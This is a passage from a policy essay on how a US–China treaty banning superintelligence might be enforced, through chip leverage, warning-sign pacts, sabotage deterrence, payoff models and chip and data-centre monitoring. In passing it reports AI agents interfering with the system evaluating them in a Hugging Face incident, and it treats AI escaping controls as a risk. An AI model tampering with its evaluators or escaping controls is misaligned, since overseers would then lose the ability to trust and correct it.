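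How well this works depends on which countries join. Suppose a country exports $50 billion of AI products a year and meeting the standards would cost it $20 billion (both figures are invented). If certified countries buy 60 percent of those exports, exclusion would cost it $30 billion, so it complies. If they buy only 30 percent, it would lose $15 billion and does better by not complying. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive could be powerful if countries like the US and China took part. They compare it to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market.

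Market exclusion seems well suited to restraining a medium-sized country that wants to sell AI, but it is a poor way to stop the US or China from building ASI. A government that expected a decisive advantage from ASI would not care much about losing a few years of exports. Trager's proposal also deals with civilian AI, and market exclusion would not affect a secret military project that sells nothing.

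Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would include the US and China. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused. Enforcement would ultimately be up to each government, which might be enough to control a reckless company but offers little protection if the government itself violates the treaty.

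### Chips as leverage over China

The US has a more specific form of leverage over China, because American and allied companies lead in designing and making the most advanced AI chips. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the US must be prepared to threaten "throttling", which means holding back China's AI by restricting its supply of chips. The US would offer to relax the restrictions in return for pacing.

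Under this proposal, the chip restrictions are something to bargain with, whereas Dodge and Hochberg's plan would deny China chips to win the race.

The threat would work best if China received chips gradually. When the US decided in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling millions could upend the AI race, but that the effect would be far less dramatic if the US limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage. Likewise, if China got ten years' worth of chips on the day it signed a treaty, the US would have little left to withhold. With monthly deliveries, China would lose the next delivery if it violated the treaty, although it could keep using the chips it already had.

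Relaxing the restrictions would also make cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers, one six months behind the other. In the model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the US might persuade China to sign by offering chips, but supplying them could leave the US much less time to respond if China cheated.

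The US could lose this leverage as China learns to make its own advanced chips. Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are not yet ready for production. American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by still servicing equipment there, and Chiu argues that existing US export rules could address this. Restricting these services might preserve the leverage longer, but each new restriction also gives China more reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

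US policy is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the US as undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its technology controls, and predicts something in between. If Washington lifts chip restrictions in exchange for something else, such as trade concessions, it can no longer offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement to pace AI development.

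The US could punish China by withholding chips, but China couldn't do the same to the US. China has some economic leverage of its own because it dominates the processing of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need. But a treaty that relied mainly on American chip restrictions would give China little assurance that the US would comply.

### Agreeing in advance when to brake

All of these penalties require someone to decide that a state has gone too far. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests settling what counts as too far before a crisis. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the US and China will not agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but could agree on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of AI systems that copy themselves or build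 their own successors.

The two governments would draw up a list of warning signs. These might include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate the tests that people use to evaluate them
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- methods of development that make it much harder for people to see what the systems are doing

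If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for the safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work before anyone reached it. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying makes strategic sense.

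The proposal has a political advantage because neither government has to slow down on the day it signs, and each may believe that a pause will never be needed or that its rival will have to pause first. But the main dispute could then come later, when a country close to a breakthrough has to admit that a warning sign has appeared. If the signs are vague, the country could easily deny it. Wagman points out that in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. That looks like the second sign on the list, and the US and China would have to agree on whether such an incident should trigger a pause.

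One way to deter cheating might be to copy the Financial Action Task Force, an international body whose risk group Wagman chaired. It can't fine a country for tolerating money laundering, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of dealing with them. A similar list for AI could make investors and chip suppliers cautious about a country that ignored its brakes. Like market exclusion, this would probably work better on smaller countries than on the US or China.

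### Deterrence without a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would try to stop each other from building ASI even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They expect any great power to see a rival's ASI project as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use ASI to dominate it or lose control of the ASI. Each power would therefore threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects, and would hold back from building ASI itself because it expected them to do the same. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

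MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. States would start with milder disruption and escalate if the project continued.

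Critics have mainly attacked the trigger and the strength of the threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that automated research is a bad trigger because AI takes over research gradually, and no single step is clearly a violation. A foreign government would also struggle to see what was happening inside a lab. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest threatening sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one.

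Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is a fair point about attacks on a power grid, which are rare and obvious, but it is less convincing for AI research, which companies do every day and want to automate a little more each month.

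Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, thinks it might take only days or weeks, which could leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its ASI project, because it loses the project whether it gives in or is sabotaged.

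Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that succeeding is worth *W* to the state, that sabotage would stop it with probability *q*, and that being sabotaged would cost it *C* more than stopping voluntarily. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qC*. The threat works only if

*C* > *W*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

If sabotage always succeeds, any extra loss *C* is enough to deter a state. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, *C* has to be more than a ninth of the value of ASI. If it succeeds half the time, *C* has to exceed the whole value of ASI. Imposing a loss that large would probably mean attacking much more than the project itself.

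MIRI thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. In war games it describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress. MIRI therefore expects states that rely on MAIM to move from disabling AI projects towards threatening other targets, which is much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a rival. The rival might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack, and would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are plausible, but they would only slow a race, and a treaty meant to prevent ASI has to do more than that.

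In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would see the danger soon enough. They also question whether either country could get a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could become a huge one once AI is used to build better AI. They also expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, whatever politicians believe.

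MIRI's critique recommends lines that are easier to monitor and that a state would cross much earlier, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. MIRI's draft agreement later took roughly this approach. MIRI and Hendrycks therefore agree that the threat of force is needed, and disagree mostly about when to use it. MIRI's version seems easier to enforce, because a limit on chips is clearer than a limit on automated research and leaves more time to respond. But it would also require states to give up much more AI, so they are less likely to agree to it.

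### The designs compared

| Design | Who acts | Trigger | Speed | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The US–China council, or any party alone | Breaking the limits on training, chips or research | Days for complaints and inspections, faster in an emergency | Lost trade at first, possibly war later |
| Certification | All certified states | A state fails the agreed standards | Probably months or years | Lost trade in AI products |
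| Chip throttling | The US and its allies | China refuses a deal or breaks one | New deliveries stop at once, but existing chips keep working | Lost sales, and a stronger Chinese chip industry |
| Wagman's pact | Each government brakes its own developers, and others penalise cheating | Agreed warning signs | Before a dangerous ability arrives, if both sides accept the signs | Slower AI at home, plus the cost of any penalties |
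| MAIM | Any state capable of sabotage | A rival automates AI research | Has to be faster than the recursion | Retaliation, possibly war |

The penalties that are easiest to impose mostly take longer to work. A government could start with them and keep force in reserve, as MIRI's draft does, but this works only if the government discovers the violation early enough for sanctions to have an effect.

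### Could the threat start a war?

Threatening to attack a nuclear power's data centres could cause the disaster that a treaty is meant to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the US and China, and that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. A government might also act on bad intelligence and start a conflict by attacking an ordinary data centre.

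Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to ASI and would exist without MAIM. Even without it, a country that thought its rival was about to dominate it might attack, probably with less warning and no agreed limits. They also deny that sabotage is aggression, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. They add that states could make the situation less volatile by discussing their red lines and escalating in small steps.

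*Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, since a race also raises the risk of escalation. But it treats escalation as a substantive downside of deterrence, and predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better hardware and methods will make dangerous AI easier to build. It adds that a state relying on deterrence needs AI systems that strongly favour that state and police its rivals, and that training systems this way could make them more likely to seek power.

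Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is good if the only alternative is an unrestrained race. It is less relevant to whether a treaty should threaten force, because a treaty might reduce the fear of a race by other means. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the US could make a preventive war less likely by showing that it is holding back. During the Cold War, the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this made them less suited to winning a nuclear war.

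Scher and colleagues answer the objection with the restrictions in Article XII. Attacks are a last resort and must stop once the threat is gone, and the parties promise not to retaliate. The short deadlines for complaints and inspections are also meant to persuade a frightened government to wait for an answer before it attacks.

The promise not to retaliate is the weakest of these safeguards. If China had secretly broken the ban and the US bombed one of its data centres, the US would be relying on China to keep another promise in the same agreement. The promise is more useful when the target is in a third country. If the US struck a rogue project in a smaller state, China would already have agreed that such an attack was not a provocation, which could stop a local strike from turning into a war between great powers.

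The US and China may also find each other's threats to attack hard to believe. Suppose American leaders thought a Chinese project had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and bombing it had a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear war that would be equally bad. They would do better not to attack, and if China knew this, the threat wouldn't deter it. The threat becomes credible only if American leaders fear ASI more than the war they might start.

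China could make such threats too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. China, which has far fewer AI chips, threatens war unless the US slows down, and the US accepts an agreement under which inspectors mostly monitor American facilities. In return, China might get access to older American models or a share of the economic benefits. Rivals have most reason to threaten the country in the lead, although American supporters of coercion usually picture the US as the enforcer.

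## How much a state would gain by defecting

In the repeated game, slow discovery of cheating weakens the deterrent but doesn't remove it, because other states still punish the cheater eventually. They would be unable to punish a state that had gained a decisive advantage from ASI.

Deterrence then depends on the chance that other states discover the project and stop it before it succeeds. The chance needed to deter a state depends mostly on how much it expects to gain by cheating.

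### A prize that ends the contest

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Complying with the treaty is worth 3 to a state. If it cheats and other states stop it in time, it ends up with 1. If it cheats and succeeds, it gets *W*. When *q* is the chance that other states stop it, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *q*)*W* + *q*.

This is no better than complying if

*q* ≥ (*W* − 3) / (*W* − 1).

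If winning is worth 20, *q* has to be at least 17/19, or 89 percent. If winning is worth 100, it has to be 98 percent. A harsher penalty lowers these figures, as the last column shows:

| Value of winning (*W*) | *q* needed if a stopped cheat gets 1 | *q* needed if a stopped cheat gets −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 13% |
| 20 | 89% | 57% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |

A state that cheats on an ordinary arms treaty might expect a prize of about 5. Inspectors who caught and stopped four out of five cheats would easily deter that state, but with the milder penalty they would fail to deter one that expected a prize of 20.

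Penalties help a lot when the prize is moderate but much less when it is enormous. If a state values winning at 100 and other countries have only an even chance of stopping it, then to deter it they would have to threaten a punishment that leaves it at −94 on the same scale, which is close to destroying it.

Doubt about how much ASI would be worth doesn't lower the required *q* much either. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance that ASI would be decisive and worth 100, and that otherwise it would be worth 5. The average is 24, and *q* still has to be 91 percent. So even someone who thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely can't conclude that ordinary arms-control inspections would be good enough.

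The formula assumes that governments value a gamble at its average payoff. Leaders who dislike gambles would be easier to deter than the formula implies, and leaders who expect to lose power anyway might be harder to deter.

### When the winner might lose control

So far the example treats ASI as safe for whoever builds it. Now suppose there is a chance *c* that the winner's system causes a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone, including the winner. With *W* at 20, successful cheating is worth

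20(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 20 − 120*c*.

If *c* is 5 percent, successful cheating is worth 14, and the required *q* falls from 89 to 85 percent. If *c* is 10 percent, successful cheating is worth 8, and the required *q* falls to 71 percent. If *c* is above about 14 percent, successful cheating is worth less than the 3 the state gets by complying, so the state would comply even if it were certain that nobody would ever find out.

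The threshold rises quickly with the value a government places on winning. A government that valued winning at 100 would be tempted to defect until *c* reached about 49 percent, while one that valued it at 5 would be tempted only until *c* reached about 2 percent.

### Fear of the other side

A state that doesn't want to cheat might still do so because it expects its rival to. To see how strong this motive is, set *c* at 15 percent, just above the point where temptation disappears. Suppose also that losing the race is worth −20 and neither side can detect the other's project.

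| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 3 | −32 |
| State cheats | 2 | −15 |

If the state complies while its rival cheats, it has an 85 percent chance of losing the race and a 15 percent chance of suffering the catastrophe, for an expected payoff of −32. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the 20 for winning and the −20 for losing cancel out, and the risk of catastrophe makes the expected payoff −15.

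This is a stag hunt in which cooperation is very fragile. Complying is better than cheating by only 1 point if the rival complies, but worse by 17 points if the rival cheats. The state should therefore comply only if it thinks the rival's chance of cheating is below 1 in 18. Inspectors wouldn't need to deter cheating in this case, but they would need to convince each state that its rival was very unlikely to cheat.

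More danger makes the treaty sturdier:

| Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Highest chance of rival cheating at which complying is still better |
|---|---|
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 81% |

The limit rises because cheating on a rival that complies becomes less attractive, and because losing the race matters less when the winner will probably destroy everyone.

How much a government dreads losing also affects this limit, although it didn't affect the 14 percent threshold. If *c* is 15 percent and losing is as bad as the catastrophe itself, the limit drops from 1 in 18 to 1 in 52. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) expresses this dread, predicting that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

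### The hardware-guarantee model

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a more optimistic calculation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study a proposed security processor for AI chips that could prove to outsiders how a chip had been used, or block forbidden work. In an appendix, they examine whether two rival states would keep an agreement based on such chips.

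They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of both losing and catastrophe at 0. In their model, discovery doesn't stop the cheat. It restarts the race, with the cheat somewhat ahead. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning the race) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning the race might be worth 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping to the treaty, and that the race might carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. On those numbers, a state would gain from cheating only if it then had more than a 74 percent chance of winning. They think fast detection could plausibly keep a cheater's chance below that, since in a race between equals each side starts with a 50 percent chance.

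The limit depends heavily on the choice of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie reason that states that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put winning at 2 to 10, while states mostly content with what they have would put it near 1. Raising the value from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 74 to 56 percent, which leaves room for only a small head start.

They also write that an agreement holds, whatever the cheating state's chance of winning, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. If the value of winning is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent, not 67 percent, so the error makes their agreement look less stable than it is.

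The two models give very similar results for the temptation to defect. The prize of 20 used above is about 1.17 on Aarne and Petrie's scale, and the corrected formula gives the same 14 percent threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5, which corresponds to a prize of about 55 on the scale used above.

They differ more about how bad losing would be. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this could make cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit falls from 74 to 61 percent. If losing is worth more than about 0.72, the limit falls below 50 percent, and a state gains by cheating even if the other side notices immediately and joins the race on equal terms. Their conclusion that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions therefore holds only if governments regard defeat as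 nearly as bad as extinction. It would be odd for a treaty to depend on this, though some governments may hold that view.

Aarne and Petrie's comparison of two kinds of agreement is more robust. If chips are used only to prove compliance, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the agreement at once, which keeps the rival's lead small. If chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the restriction could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. They therefore expect the first kind to be more stable, unless a cheating state could do decisive damage within hours.

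The leading state might not join at all. On the paper's suggested figures, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would get a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from the treaty, so it would refuse. But the other side could change that decision by improving the leader's terms by only 8 percent.

### The size of the lead

American leaders have often assumed that the US would win. In September, Trump put the American lead over China at roughly a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). Scher and colleagues estimated about half that.

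Chinese commentators describe a smaller and shrinking gap. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 is open-weight (anyone can download and run it), so other countries need not be far behind China.

Such rankings cover only the models that companies have released. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, notes that the Hugging Face break-in involved an OpenAI model stronger than any the company had released. The real gap could be wider than the rankings suggest, and a Chinese government that suspected this would find it harder to trust a treaty.

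A defector's lead might not last. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, the thinking behind the American chip controls of 2023 and January 2025 was that if the US could delay China by a few years, American companies would reach superintelligence first and give the US a "permanent and decisive" advantage. Brookings doubted this because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall, but later progress has removed that reason for doubt. The reasoning still depends on the controls working for long enough.

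They do seem to hurt. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in another Party magazine, Yang (2026) concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and lacks a mature software ecosystem. Yang expects the pressure to push Chinese engineers towards new designs, and thinks China's abundant electricity and huge industrial base will matter more as competition moves from building models to using them. Zhou similarly reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on growth.

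Spying could also erase a lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, a secret American project might help China too, which would make cheating less valuable to the US. But China would gain more from its own secret project if it could use stolen American methods in it.

A lead of six months or a year would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly during that time.

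### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

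METR said its estimate was uncertain and that it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On the benchmark behind the estimate, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

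Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers." If a few pages of a report could speed up rivals, part of Anthropic's advantage consists of ideas that a spy could copy.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. These accounts may be compatible if the gains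 came late in the year or the two statements were about different things, but together they don't support a confident conclusion.

Even METR's central estimate falls well short of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the US is six months ahead and its rate of progress doubles while China's stays the same. After a year, the US would be ahead by 18 months of progress at the old rate. That lead is much bigger but not clearly decisive. It would grow more slowly if Chinese labs also used AI to speed up their research. A decisive lead would be more plausible if each generation of models sped up AI research more than the last, but a single doubling doesn't show that this is happening.

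Governments may struggle to tell how much a state would gain by defecting. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a developer can be unsure about its own models, a foreign intelligence agency will probably be less sure, and a frightened government may assume the worst.

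### Whether adoption would limit the prize

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between how well AI performs on easily checked tasks and how well it performs on open-ended ones.

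If they are right, the country with the best model would still need years to rebuild its factories, ministries and armed forces around it. Its rivals could copy the model or impose sanctions in the meantime. Winning might then be worth 5 instead of 20 or 100, and an even chance of stopping a state that cheats would be enough to deter it. The contest would also continue after the breakthrough, so the threat of losing later cooperation would matter again.

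Some in China also argue that slow adoption limits the gains from AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy spending on AI has raised productivity among data-centre operators and software developers but hardly anywhere else. If that continues, the US could have the best models and still gain no lasting advantage over a country that was better at using AI.

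This argument is convincing for the economy, but less so for war. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new system, whereas a cyber unit could start using one the day it received it. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* by Zvi Mowshowitz lists decisive cyber weapons and advanced drone swarms among the ways AI might bring military dominance. Drones still need factories, but cyber weapons mostly don't, and a government trying to win quickly would choose whatever it could put to use with the least preparation.

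Evidence about today's systems also may not apply to ASI. ASI would outdo people at tasks such as reorganising companies and planning military campaigns, so it could probably remove some of the obstacles that now slow adoption, though not the time it takes to pour concrete or test a missile. Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to think that a state would gain less than the most alarmed strategists suppose, but a government would have to be very confident in their view to ignore the possibility of a decisive advantage.

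### How dangerous experts think it is

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, which Aarne and Petrie cite, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, has put the chance of losing control of AI completely at 10 to 20 percent. Zhong quotes this figure alongside the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

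If the prize is 20 and the survey's 5 percent estimate is right, cheating would be attractive unless the chance of being stopped was at least 85 percent. Hinton's range extends above and below the 14 percent threshold.

But the *c* in the example should be higher than either figure, because it is the chance of disaster once somebody has raced to build ASI and won. The survey asked about the overall chance of disaster, including futures in which states coordinate or nobody builds ASI. Aarne and Petrie make a similar adjustment when they choose 10 percent for a race without coordination, though their figure also covers disasters short of extinction, such as a war between great powers. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in AI, and its respondents disagreed very widely, which the median doesn't show.

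In any case, presidents and party leaders decide whether to break a treaty, and they need not believe the researchers.

### What Washington believes

Trump's public statements imply that a state would gain a lot by winning in AI and risk little. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and accused unnamed "negative forces" of raising dangers that won't materialise (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

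Taken literally, these beliefs make a treaty very hard to enforce. If winning is worth 100 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, other states would need a 98 percent chance of stopping an American project. Bessent's remark that China won't pause adds the other motive for cheating. A government nearly certain that its rival would race should race too, at every level of danger in the table above.

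Trump may not mean his remarks literally, or may have changed his mind. Before he met Xi in September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi would agree on some "joint guardrails", and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super."

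Other American politicians are somewhere in between. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", but also that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. A government with a moderate *c* and a great fear of losing would take roughly this position. It might keep a treaty, but only with very good evidence that China was keeping it too.

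### What Beijing believes

Official Chinese writing now describes the danger more starkly than Trump does. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, *Qiushi*, 16 November 2026) warns that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

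Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but does not call for slowing down. The article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health, and criticises countries that impose export controls on their own. Xi's formula from July is that AI should run both fast and steadily, as 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explains. Zhong likewise says that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the answer to the danger. Some readers take the November article as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy.

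The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the country's intelligence chief, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. A party that worries about losing power to AI has a selfish reason for restraint, but it might equally decide that it needs to control the most powerful AI itself.

The Chinese government may also expect to gain less by defecting. In one post, jacquesthibs reports the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in ASI. A government with that view would have little reason to cheat on a ban on ASI, since it wouldn't expect cheating to produce it. But jacquesthibs also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and warns that opinion can shift quickly. A treaty that held because China doubted ASI was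 possible could fail soon after the first convincing sign that it was.

All of this is weak evidence of what either government would do. Trump has an election-year reason to sound confident, and Beijing may hope that talk of shared danger will help get chip restrictions lifted. Budgets and orders to domestic labs would be more informative. Either government making its own companies slow down before a deal would be much better evidence of a high *c* than an article or a speech.

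### Findings that would change the numbers

Some of the disagreement about these numbers should shrink as evidence comes in. The table lists findings that would be especially informative.

| Input | Would go up if | Would go down if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | Each generation of AI sped up research more than the last, at one country's labs only | The strongest models took years to change military or economic power |
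| Size of the lead | Chinese labs fell further behind for lack of chips | Chinese labs matched new American models using Chinese chips |
| Chance of catastrophe | AI agents kept escaping controls that their developers had expected to work | Researchers could reliably control systems more capable than themselves |
| Expected chance that the rival cheats | Inspectors or spies found a hidden project | Years of intrusive inspections turned up nothing |

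Some of these inputs matter more than others. With a prize of 20, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a payoff of 1 for a cheat that is stopped, *q* has to be 85 percent. Doubling the prize alone to 40 raises this to 94 percent, and doubling the chance of catastrophe alone lowers it to 71 percent. Reducing the stopped cheat's payoff alone to −10 lowers it to 46 percent.

The penalty therefore has the largest effect of the three changes and is also the easiest for a treaty's drafters to choose. But other states have to impose it before the project succeeds, so its value depends on how early they can discover the cheating.

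## Whether cheating could be detected in time

Whether discovery comes early enough depends on three periods of time. Let *L* be the detection lag (the time between the start of cheating and its discovery), *R* the time other states need to respond, and *B* the defector's breakout time. The other states stop the project only if

*L* + *R* < *B*.

Suppose a secret project needs 24 months to build superintelligence, and other governments need six months to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors then have less than 18 months to find the project. If the only response were sanctions that took 24 months to work, even finding the project on its first day would be too late.

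Nobody can know these times in advance, so deterrence depends on the chance that discovery comes early enough. In the earlier example with a prize of 20 and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, other states needed an 85 percent chance of stopping the project, or 46 percent with a harsher penalty. Discovery also has to produce evidence strong enough to make governments act, and a blurred photograph of an unexplained building probably wouldn't be enough.

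Monitoring that finds a forbidden training run only after the model is finished is not much use, because the developer can copy the model to other computers. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes this point in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, where he writes that such monitoring "provides information, not a warning."

Drafters can lengthen the breakout time by banning an earlier step. If a treaty forbids keeping large groups of chips outside monitored sites, as MIRI's draft does, a state violates it as soon as it hides such a group elsewhere, which may be months or years before anyone trains a dangerous system on those chips.

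### Chip records

Governments can monitor the supply of AI chips because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production at any factory they couldn't track. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

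Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the data centres for only about 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

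The records come from companies, which a government could order to falsify them. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and don't examine how the US would check what Chinese chipmakers report. American inspectors would probably need access to Chinese factories, which China would find much harder to accept than handing over invoices. Without that access, chip records would mainly help the US track foreign chips in China, and China is trying to depend less on those.

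### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips get hot, and the massive chillers that cool them show up in satellite images, as Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The sites it has tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Rivals would therefore have about a year or more to notice a country building a new site of that size.

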